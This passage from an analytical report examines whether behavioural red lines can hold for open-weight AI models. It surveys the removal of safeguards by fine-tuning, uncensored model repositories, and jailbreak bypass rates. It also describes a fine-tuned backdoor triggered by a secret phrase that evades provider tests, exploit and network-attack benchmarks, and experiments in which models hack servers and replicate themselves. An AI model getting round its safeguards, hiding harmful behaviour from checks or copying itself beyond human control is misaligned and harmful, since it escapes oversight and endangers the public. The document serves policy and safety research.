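The score is only a rough guide. Multiplying assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on harmless ones, which could overstate the help it gives. The sample was also small, with only two model families, and their safeguards were fairly basic. One removal technique lowered accuracy on harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, although the loss was smaller in larger models and another technique did almost no damage. The 405-billion-weight model was too big for the team's standard setup on eight high-end GPUs, so they had to handle it separately. The figure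 of a few dollars comes from smaller models, and the largest ones now available would need more equipment and skill.

A model's size does little to protect its refusals. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* reports tests of twenty altered models that other people had already published. On average, they complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests, such as requests for election disinformation or criminal instructions, compared with 19.2% for unaltered models. Some altered models with 14 billion weights complied as often as ones with 70 billion. The altered models still failed to comply with one request in five, so they complied less often than the best laboratory results would suggest.

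With some models, users may not need to change the weights. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, November 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly and with up to 99.4% after a simple bypass.

### Altered models in circulation

Someone who wants a model without refusals can usually download one. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, counts 3,471 modified models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards. At least 1,055 accounts published them between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other users repackaged these models into 8,164 further copies, mostly compressed to run on ordinary computers.

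Copies make altered models hard to remove. One account had published 192 altered models, and other people had made about 1,800 copies of them. If Hugging Face deletes an original, its copies stay up under other names, and some are on other sites.

Production sped up in November 2025, when new software automated work that had required an understanding of a model's internal workings. 10a Labs found that output rose from about 89 originals a month to about 338. In WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), the NPR reporter Huo Jingnan writes that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular method, compared with about 600 in 2024. Noam Schwartz, whose company tests AI models for safety, told NPR that the work used to be a job for a senior employee at a leading AI lab, and that anyone with a $400 laptop could now do it.

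The altered models and their copies would make up about 0.4% of the 2,669,509 public model repositories, or project pages, that *Learning From the Best* (2026) counted on Hugging Face at the end of February 2026. An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 altered models among more than 700,000 language models, or about 1.7%. The two searches used different methods, so comparing their results does not give a growth rate.

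Downloads are a better sign of demand. The models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* averaged 15,461 downloads each, or almost 180 million in total. Repeat and automated downloads inflate the total, and a few very popular models raise the average, since fewer than 8% of the models had more than 10,000 downloads. Even so, demand probably extends beyond a small group of hobbyists.

It is much harder to say how dangerous the altered models are. About 41% of those 10a Labs found have three to eight billion weights, making them small enough to run on a laptop and far smaller than the most capable open-weight models. Many people want them for harmless or at least legal reasons, including pornography and fiction. WYSU mentions security research and police simulations of terrorist attacks as legitimate uses. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications built on altered models and classified 411, a quarter,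 as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers had designed them for purposes such as fraud or hacking. It could not tell whether the rest were meant for harm. Little is known about what people ask the models in private.

The count also leaves out every model whose makers weakened its refusals by accident, as can happen with the harmless fine-tuning that Qi and colleagues tried. Nobody labels these models as altered, and their makers may not know that the refusals are weaker.

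### The same weakness in hosted models

Fine-tuning removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model, more completely than those of the open-weight Llama 2. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) uses this result to object to restricting only open weights. Most commercial providers let customers fine-tune at least some models, so in Gomes's view restricting downloads "addresses one vector of the fine-tuning problem" and leaves the deeper weakness in place. Hosted models can also be attacked through prompts. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have made these models more resistant to jailbreaks, but that attackers still succeed at a high rate.

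The usual reply is that a host can respond to an attack made through its fine-tuning service. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* calls such an attack "detectable and revocable by the provider" and says that an attack on downloaded weights is neither.

Providers can miss harmful fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on up to a hundred plainly harmful examples, and as far as they could tell, OpenAI's screening did not react to any of them. GPT-4 flagged all hundred when asked to judge them, so better screening was possible. But GPT-4 and every other tool they tried missed a set of ten examples with no openly harmful content. After fine-tuning on those ten, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave replies with the highest harmfulness rating to as many as 87.3% of the test requests.

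A provider can also add its own examples of safe replies to whatever a customer uploads. In the experiment, adding a hundred of these cut the share of replies with the worst grade from 91.8% to 23.0%, still well above the original model's 1.8%. Another option is to test the finished model before the customer can use it, but Qi and colleagues showed that a customer can hide the change from such a test. Replies from one of their models got the worst grade on only 4.2% of ordinary test requests, but on 63.3% when the requests included a secret phrase. The researchers told OpenAI about their results before publishing, so its defenses may have improved since.

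The word *revocable* is more accurate. The altered GPT-3.5 Turbo never left OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI could delete it and the customer had no file to share. Every attacker on a hosted service has to get an account and avoid the provider's attention, whereas one person with downloaded weights can remove the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else to use. This difference seems more important than the cost of fine-tuning, which is trivial in both cases.

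Jailbreaks also tend to be weaker than retraining. Lermen and colleagues tried a simple jailbreak on the original Llama 2 models, which still refused between 35% and 55% of 520 harmful instructions. With the same jailbreak, the 70-billion-weight model they had retrained refused none.

Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may also be able to use open-weight models to find flaws in similar closed models, because they can experiment on their own copy without anyone watching.

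The objection is strongest when a single answer does the damage. If a jailbreak gets a hosted model to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, the provider can close the account but can't take back the explanation. The advantage of hosting is then limited to preventing further explanations. Cutting off access partway through is much more useful against a cyberattack that needs a model's help over several weeks.

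Gomes is also right that hosting a model does not keep it within a red line unless the provider makes an effort. A company that sells fine-tuning without screening the jobs offers little more protection than one that publishes its weights, at least until somebody complains. That is a good reason to regulate hosted models too, but it does little to justify treating downloads the same way, because a regulator can require a provider to screen its fine-tuning jobs and check that it does, while the developer of a downloaded model has no such jobs to screen.

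## Whether a safeguard can be made to survive download

If developers could build a durable safeguard, one that still works after someone with the weights has tried to remove it, they could publish capable models without giving up behavioral red lines.

Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a developer can only hope to make removing it laborious. Researchers have tried to do this by training finished models to resist tampering and by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data.

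### Training a finished model to resist tampering

A little fine-tuning undoes ordinary refusals because the withheld knowledge is still in the weights. One kind of tamper-resistant training simulates this attack. The developer copies the model, fine-tunes the copy on harmful examples as an attacker would, and measures how much harmful help it then gives. The developer then adjusts the original's weights so that the same attack would achieve less, and repeats the process many times. Another method, circuit breaking, trains the model so that its internal calculations are scrambled when the subject is dangerous and unchanged otherwise. Unlearning methods are meant to remove the model's knowledge of a subject altogether.

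Developers often report that such defenses withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but other teams have broken them much sooner. When Casper and colleagues reviewed the research, the best result they knew of from outside testing was a defense that withstood several hundred steps of fine-tuning, each on a small batch of examples. Defenses that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. One likely reason defenses fail sooner in outside tests is that developers train a model against a narrow class of attacks, and an attacker can choose a different one.

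*TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. Five of them were versions of a Llama model that other researchers had hardened. For every model, hardened or not, at least one kind of tampering worked while lowering the model's score on a test of general ability by no more than a tenth. The tests used the weights that the other researchers had published, so a faulty re-creation of the defenses can't explain why the hardened models failed.

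A durable defense of this kind may still be possible. But several hundred steps is a low barrier, because anyone who can run a hundred almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run more.

### Deep Ignorance

Filtering the training data is more promising. The UK AI Security Institute counts control over training data among the most important techniques for managing the risks of open-weight models. (It is not a neutral judge, since its staff helped to run the main experiment.)

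In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights and processed 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One model trained on unfiltered text. For the others, the team first removed documents about the biology most relevant to weapons.

The filter had two stages. The team used an existing language model to draw up a list of key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. A simple program then searched the training text for those terms and let through any document that contained fewer than two of them, about 92% of the total. A small AI model, trained on examples that experts had labeled, scored the rest to separate the worrying documents from ordinary biology. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that went into training. In the strictest version, the team skipped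 the second stage and discarded every document the word search had caught, about 8% of the total.

O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with multiple-choice questions on harmless knowledge related to biological weapons. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the standard test, compared with 25% for guessing, so the team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On a harder version, in which the models could not compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology.

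The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as the best defenses added after training. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly eroded circuit breaking but taught the filtered models nothing about dangerous biology, so a company that adapts such a model to its own documents is unlikely to weaken the safeguard by accident.

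The filtered models' main weakness was that they could still answer questions well when given the relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper and shown to the models with that summary. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from answering these questions well, but no combination of defenses survived an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. Trying to teach the models false biology also failed, and often increased their knowledge of the real subject.

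O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that even their main result is modest in absolute terms. The 300 million tokens are about 0.06% of what the models processed in training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that someone with suitable text could reverse the filtering for about $50. They assume that the 17 hours on two GPUs reported in *Deep Ignorance* covered all four of its fine-tuning runs. If each run took 17 hours, the cost would be $170.

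Fine-tuning costs more on a larger model. For a model with a trillion weights, about 145 times the size of these, the same number of steps might cost between $7,000 and $25,000, though nobody has tested whether that many would be enough. That price would deter a curious teenager but probably not a well-funded terrorist group.

The text may be harder to get than the computing power. The documents and test questions the team borrowed for its experiments cost their makers over $200,000, even though they are fairly harmless and cover published science. O'Brien and colleagues expect a dangerous collection to take more expertise to assemble. If they are right, the filter works mostly because the material it removes is scarce.

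### Later tests of filtering

At least four teams have since tested filtering, none on a language model as large as those in *Deep Ignorance*. They consistently found that filtering removes knowledge selectively and has a greater effect on larger models, but their results on how long the effect lasts are less encouraging.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They compared removing whole documents from the training data with removing only the medical words and phrases inside them. With only the words and phrases removed, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents, as O'Brien and colleagues had done, reduced this ability much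 less, to that of an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power.

Rathi and Radford also measured how much fine-tuning on medical papers each model needed to match an unfiltered one. The model trained with the finer filter needed 13 times as much as one treated with a leading unlearning method. The model trained with the whole-document filter needed 1.5 times as much, a far smaller advantage than the tenfold one in *Deep Ignorance*. But the two experiments measured different things. Rathi and Radford scored how well a model predicts medical papers, which can improve partly because the model picks up their style, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions.

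Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text and help biologists predict the effects of mutations. They trained models with up to three billion weights, leaving all viral proteins out of the training data for some of them. The filtered models were worse at predicting viral proteins but about as good with others. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model. Most of the relevant sequences are public, so an attacker would not face the shortage of data that *Deep Ignorance* partly relies on.

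It is unclear whether filtering becomes harder to reverse as models grow. The larger protein models needed more data to catch up, but *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) found the opposite for language models. Its smallest model, with 113 million weights, needed about 130,000 tokens of medical papers to match an unfiltered model of the same size, while its largest, with about a billion weights, needed 100,000.

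Glarou and Jaggi found a way to strengthen the filter. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they added one step that made the model slightly worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had removed. The largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, over 20 times as many as with filtering alone, and its performance on general text hardly changed. The advantage grew with model size. But two million tokens is still only about 0.01% of the model's original training, and someone who wanted a medical model could download that much text in minutes.

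Companies already filter training data to some extent, but they publish too little about their methods for outsiders to judge the results. OpenAI used some of these techniques in its gpt-oss models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the company said that versions fine-tuned for harm did not reach its thresholds for high capability. That result doesn't show that the filter was responsible, and Casper and colleagues cite a finding that the filtering applied to gpt-oss was ineffective. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the real-world effect of tamper resistance and filtering as a key gap in the evidence.

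### A model that refuses and a model that cannot

A model may fail to give usable instructions for making a nerve agent because it was trained to refuse or because it never learned the chemistry. Someone who only types in questions may be unable to tell which, particularly if a model that never learned the chemistry was also trained to refuse. Once a user has trained the refusals away, a model that learned the chemistry explains the method, while one that didn't makes something up. For instance, one of Rathi and Radford's models, which lacked medical knowledge, wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

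A model that doesn't know how to make a weapon may still invent a useless recipe when asked for one. This crosses a red line that requires refusing every request for help with a weapon, even though nobody is in danger, but not one that forbids only *substantial* help. A developer can try to satisfy both versions by teaching such a model to refuse. Rathi and Radford did this with medical questions, and models trained on data with only the medical words and phrases removed learned to refuse at twice the rate of unfiltered models. The model trained on data with whole documents removed learned poorly and also refused many ordinary questions. Users can remove these refusals like any others, leaving only the model's lack of knowledge.

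Filtering is therefore consistent with the argument that behavioral red lines cannot bind open-weight models. Under that argument, developers can still release a model that lacks the dangerous capability, and filtering is a way to produce one. A filtered model stays within a red line because it lacks the capability to cross it, so the rule a regulator can enforce is now about capability. Tamper-resistant training, by contrast, would let a model keep both its dangerous knowledge and its refusals after release if it worked, and a red line on behavior would then hold as written.

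The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Chinese company Z.ai wrote with the safety organization Concordia AI, says filtering is appealing because "a capability that was never learned cannot be reactivated". That is true, but an attacker can still teach the model the missing capability. A filtered model is unable to help with a weapon only in the sense that it would first need a certain amount of extra training, on text that may be hard to find. A rule about capability would have to specify how much extra training it allows for.

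It would also have to specify what information the model may be given. AI models increasingly search the web and read what they find, and the filtered models of *Deep Ignorance* did well in that situation. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search turns up the dangerous information, a person could have found it without the model, so the model adds little. This seems to overlook that the model can explain a paper the person finds but doesn't understand. On the other hand, human experts are better than novices at searching for technical answers, and Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models. A model trained on filtered data might then be a poor research assistant even with web access, though they knew of no direct test of this in large models.

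Filtering training data also protects against only some kinds of harm. Other researchers have filtered out toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to push into bad behavior. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small share of its training documents, but fails for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests. A red line against deceiving regulators probably concerns a general tendency, since a model can learn what a lie is without specialist literature.

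### Specialist biology and ordinary programming skill

Virology is a good subject for filtering because much of what a weapon maker would need is in specialist papers with a distinctive vocabulary. A word search can find most of these papers, and a model trained without them can still write letters and computer programs.

Filtering can weaken a model in subjects close to the one removed. Casper and colleagues read the research as suggesting that filters last when they remove a whole field of science or engineering, but not when they remove a niche topic within one. A developer that wants a lasting effect must therefore filter broadly, which also removes some useful knowledge. A vaccine researcher, for example, would then have reason to prefer an unfiltered model. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, removing medicine also made the models worse at biology, though much less so than at medicine.

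*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) offers a partial solution. During training, the developer steers what the model learns about a sensitive subject into a separate block of weights, which can later be deleted. A company could then publish the model without its virology block and offer the complete version to approved researchers as a hosted service. In models with up to five billion weights, this worked about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data. It worked better than filtering when half of the training documents had no topic label, a common problem with text from the web. The filter let unlabeled virology papers through, whereas the new method still directed much of their content into the right block.

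Hacking is much harder to remove, because it depends on ordinary programming skill. Finding a security flaw involves reading code and working out what it will do with an input its author did not expect, which programmers also do when they fix bugs. A developer could filter malicious software and published accounts of attacks from the training data, and this might make a model slower or clumsier at hacking. But a model that understands code well could rediscover many of the techniques. Removing programming ability altogether would probably work, but it would also remove one of the main reasons people use these models.

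Experiments have not settled how much filtering could achieve here. Casper and colleagues give offensive hacking and defensive security as an example of capabilities that may be too intertwined to separate. Roland and colleagues included cybersecurity among their sensitive subjects, but they used research papers and measured how well the model predicted the text of such papers. A model could do badly on that measure and still be able to break into a computer. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no way to cleanly separate a dangerous capability from a useful one when the two overlap heavily.

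Supplying information from outside also undermines data filtering more for hacking than for biology. Someone who wants a pathogen has to find the right papers before a filtered model can help with them. An attacker often has the target system's code, or can send the system requests and see how it responds, and can give all of this to the model as the model works.

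## How the argument fares for weapons, cyberattack and self-replication

The argument against behavioral red lines has six steps. Two of them hold equally for every red line, since anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. Whether the other four hold depends on what the line forbids. Something other than safeguards may keep a model from crossing it, or today's open-weight models may be unable to cross it. An attacker can also face obstacles unrelated to the model.

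### Weapons

A model crosses a red line on weapons by answering a question. If the line forbids all help, one useful reply to someone planning an attack crosses it. The IDAIS statement forbids only a substantial increase in someone's ability to design a weapon of mass destruction, so a reply that repeats a school textbook would not count.

Safeguards are clearly what stop a capable model from giving such help, but some models' safeguards work better than others'. In July 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published tests of GLM-5.2, which was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. The Chinese company Z.ai had released it the month before. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model answered sensitive biology questions much more often than US models did, and in more detail, though less often than other Chinese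 models. Well-known jailbreaks often made its answers vaguer.

CAISI scored whether the model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answer was right. A confident wrong answer would have scored as high as a correct one, so the test can't show how much the answers would have helped.

The safety nonprofit SaferAI saw even fewer refusals. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's biology tasks and was only a few months behind the hosted models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in ability, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The tasks were dual-use, meaning the same work can serve medicine or weapons, and they may have looked more innocent than CAISI's questions.

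Firmer refusals do not necessarily make a model safer after download. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refuses almost every direct harmful request, but the simple bypass described in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* worked for chemical, biological and cyber attacks.

CAISI kept the trained refusals in place in every model it tested, and it points out that people who run GLM-5.2 on their own machines can get around them, so its figures are a minimum. It did not run a worst-case evaluation on GLM-5.2, in which testers remove a model's safeguards and adapt it for harm before measuring what it can do. That would come closer to showing what a serious attacker would have.

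General science tests give some idea of how much knowledge a model's refusals keep from users. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 correctly answered 91.4% of a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, compared with 90.9% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 95.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On science olympiad problems, GLM-5.2 trailed both, scoring 74.5% to Opus 4.8's 79.5% and GPT-5.5's 79.0%. Work on weapons takes more specialized knowledge than either test covers, and a developer can filter some of that out of the training data. Still, an attacker who chose GLM-5.2 over a hosted model would not have given up much general scientific knowledge.

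The remaining obstacles are physical. A nuclear weapon requires fissile material, which states guard closely, so almost no one could build one even with perfect instructions. Chemical and biological weapons require materials that suppliers can refuse to sell and skills that usually take years in a laboratory to learn. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and plenty of money in the early 1990s, but its attempts at biological attacks failed. It did make the nerve agent sarin, and killed people with it in Matsumoto and on the Tokyo subway.

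A model can't supply materials, but it may make up for some of a user's lack of skill, because the user can describe a failed experiment and ask what went wrong as often as necessary. Written tests are a poor way to measure how much this would help a beginner. Researchers would have to compare people working in a real laboratory with and without the model's help.

These obstacles protect people without enforcing the red line. If a supplier turns a customer away, the customer has no weapon, but the model has already given the forbidden help. Someone who cares only about preventing attacks could reasonably reply that the supplier matters more than the red line. That reply is good for nuclear weapons but much weaker for biological weapons, because a single success could start an epidemic.

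The argument holds almost as written for weapons. The main doubt is about its last step, which exempts models that lack the capability to cross the red line. If the line forbids only substantial help with weapons, it is unclear which of today's open-weight models could cross it.

### Cyberattack

The IDAIS line on cyberattack forbids systems that can, on their own, cause serious financial losses or comparable harm. A single answer from a model rarely does that much damage, because an attacker has to find a flaw in the target's software, write a program that exploits it, and move through the network from one machine to the next. A model can do this work as an agent, meaning another program runs each command the model writes, returns the result and prompts the model for the next one.

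Refusals do little to prevent exploit development with open-weight models. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 thirty requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, and the model refused most of them. But it refused none of ten tasks that left out the openly malicious wording and required it to develop an exploit over as many as 300 exchanges. An attacker may therefore be able to get help by leaving out the motive, without removing the safeguards. Developers would struggle to train this weakness away, because security professionals also write exploits to find out which flaws are dangerous, and a model that refused all such work could not help them do this.

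A warning about a model can come only days before its weights are due to be released. Moonshot launched Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as a hosted model on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI tested the model together in the meantime and published a preliminary assessment on July 23 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs programs embedded in web pages. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns points for each stage it reaches, from crashing V8 to running any code the attacker likes, which amounts to taking over the target. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, while the most capable models reached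 it on an average of 20 flaws.

The overall scores were closer than this suggests. When CAISI ran ExploitBench for its report on GLM-5.2, that model scored 21%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38%, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview scored 57%. The two sets of scores are not strictly comparable, but Kimi K3 was apparently not far behind the hosted models that ordinary customers could use.

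The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best hosted models had completed it in six and seven out of ten.

A success rate of one in ten is worse for an attacker than it is reassuring for a defender, because a failed attempt costs little. If each attempt had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one success in 22 attempts would be

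1 − 0.9^22 ≈ 90%.

But one success in ten is a very rough estimate of the true rate, and the simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones. It had no defenders, models were not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had built in a route for them to find. In a real company, the failed attempts would give staff many chances to notice the attack. UK AISI / CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems by itself if someone directs it to and it starts with network access.

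The testers had the US companies' outer safeguards, which are on for the public, switched off for these comparisons to see what the models could do at their best. Kimi K3 attempted the attacks with its own safeguards in place. Callahan (2026) reported in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback.’* that Moonshot published the weights on schedule, four days after the assessment.

The IDAIS line isn't specific enough to determine whether Kimi K3 had crossed it. A break-in at a small company can cause serious losses for that company. But someone had to pick the target and get the model into the network, so the model did not act entirely on its own.

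### How far open-weight models are behind

The hosted models were a few months ahead of Kimi K3. In a separate study in July 2026, AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models trailed the best hosted ones by four to seven months in hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 did about as well on short tasks as models released four months before it, and on simulated networks it matched one almost seven months older. AISI trusts the network results less because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so the true gap may be a little smaller.

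The research group Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap between open-weight and hosted models at six to seven months in October, with GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model for hacking. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported stronger results from the model's developer, Z.ai. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of the hosted models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and trailed only those two at developing exploits. Epoch AI's estimate is probably the better guide, since a developer can choose which results to publish.

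Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, by letting it practice. In August the company was giving access only to selected security partners, but by October Epoch AI was counting the model as open-weight. Releasing it is in tension with the example on cyberoffensive agents in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which Z.ai signed. Z.ai could answer that it released a model, which becomes an agent only when someone connects it to tools, but this would be a weak defense because the tools are easy to get.

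In the newest comparison, from December, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three simulated networks with stronger security than the earlier ones (AISI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Neither model completed the hardest network. Mythos 5 dates from June and Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, so about five months later anyone could download a model with similar skill on these tests. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot had cut hacking data before it released the weights, but this evidently did not keep the model from catching up.

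AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held while the skill available to everyone has risen. This limits what even perfect safeguards on hosted models can achieve. Suppose a hosted model learns to break into a certain kind of network in June, and its provider blocks every attempt to use it that way. On current trends, an open-weight model will be able to do the same by about the end of the year. The provider has given defenders around six months to fix their systems. That delay is valuable, and AISI presents the gap as preparation time of this sort, but a red line is supposed to last longer than that.

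### Open models in real attacks

Attackers already use open-weight models. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported in November that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers use software originally meant for authorized security tests, which lets a model work as a hacking agent. The NCSC attributes the low cost of the attacks to the wide availability of this software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers offer access to hosted models without permission, so hosted models contribute to the attacks too. The NCSC did not estimate how many attacks used open models and how many used hosted ones.

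The most prominent of these programs, Artex, was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

The running costs are low. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that one long attempt to attack a simulated network would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro made less progress, however. It occasionally refused one of AISI's shorter tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

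The main obstacle outside the model is the target's security. According to the NCSC, the attackers have exploited no new kinds of weakness, their tools give them nothing a typical attacker could not already get, and good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. The attacks are also easy to detect, although the NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier.

That is better news for a well-run bank than for a small firm with a forgotten password on an old server. Defending against cyberattacks depends on millions of organizations each acting in time, and they may have less time than before. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users as updates.

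For cyberattack, the argument's second step is therefore out of date, or was never quite right. Trained refusals barely restrict these models, even before anyone tampers with them. Until recently, the models' limited skill restricted them more, but that skill is improving quickly. The conclusion still follows, because when a model refuses too little, its developer can't add filters and account checks to downloaded copies as a provider can to a hosted model.

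### Self-replication

Everyone who downloads a model makes a copy, and companies start and stop extra copies all day as demand changes. The red line on self-replication concerns only copies that a system makes without human control. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent installing a complete, working replica of itself, including the weights and the software that runs them, on other machines without human supervision.

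A hosted model that tried to copy itself would first have to get its own weights, either by breaking into the provider's servers or by tricking an employee into releasing the files. The provider's computer security therefore provides much of the restraint on a hosted model for this red line. Open release removes that obstacle, even if nobody has tampered with the model's refusals, because the model can download its weights from a public website.

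Researchers at Fudan University reported in late 2024 that open-weight models could already copy themselves. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2025 study by Pan and colleagues reached a 70% success rate with a 32-billion-weight model. But that model already had direct access to the target machine. Installing software on a computer one can already use is ordinary administrative work, so the study did not test the difficult part, which is gaining access.

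RepliBench, which Black and colleagues published in 2025, instead tested separately whether models could obtain money and computing power, get weights out of a secure system, install them on a new machine and keep running there. No model had to complete the whole process from start to finish. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a hosted model, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten tries on 15 of 20 groups of tasks.

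*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, rates autonomous replication as "weakly plausible" on the evidence of Pan and colleagues and "weakly implausible" on that of RepliBench. It adds that neither study showed a system replicating over a long period against realistic obstacles, such as having to find computing power and avoid detection. Its verdict is based on those two studies and does not account for the May 2026 findings of Air and colleagues.

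### Copying on command

Air and colleagues, publishing through Palisade Research, tested hacking and self-replication together. A person gave an agent a single instruction to break into a named server, find its login details and install a working copy of the model there. The server ran a website with one fairly simple flaw, which the agent had to discover without further help.

The most successful open-weight model was the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, which is small enough to run on one high-end GPU. It produced a working copy in 16 of 48 attempts (33%). The larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9 of 47 (19%). These figures exclude refusals, and the larger model refused in 77 of 124 attempts. If refusals count as failures, its success rate falls to 7%.

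The refusals were erratic. Copies of the larger model refused in none of their 114 attempts to attack a second server, but in 327 of 421 attempts at the next stage. Describing the job as a hacking contest or a safety test could get around the refusals. Air and colleagues did not train them away, though they note that anyone could.

Hosted models could not copy themselves in this experiment because they had no access to their own weights, so the researchers had them install the larger Qwen model instead. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 81% of attempts, excluding refusals, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier. In some runs, an agent fetched the Qwen weights from Hugging Face without being prompted to, rather than copying them from the machine it was on. A hosted model that spreads an open-weight model is not replicating itself, but published weights give it a model it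 can spread.

The most striking trial used four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Given a single instruction, Qwen3.6-27B broke into the second machine and installed a copy of itself there. That copy attacked the third machine, and the next copy attacked the fourth. The whole sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and then the researchers stopped it.

The experiment was easier for the model than a real attack would be. Each server kept its login details where a successful intruder could read them, which real websites rarely do, and none had the usual defenses. The model also knew where to attack. Outside the laboratory, it would have to search the internet for servers that have both a flaw it can exploit and GPUs powerful enough to run it. Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main bottleneck.

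A rough calculation supports them. A successful copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, and Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. In 10 days, an undetected copy would have time for 240 to 480 attempts. Even at 6%, the lowest success rate for copies attacking a new server, that would produce at least 14 new copies if it could find enough targets. The shortage of suitable targets therefore limits the spread of such a system much more than its failure rate does.

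That shortage may not last. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the best models released a year or less before them. Someone launching such a system also would not need to steal its first computer, because a machine that can run Qwen3.6-27B rents for $1 to $2 an hour.

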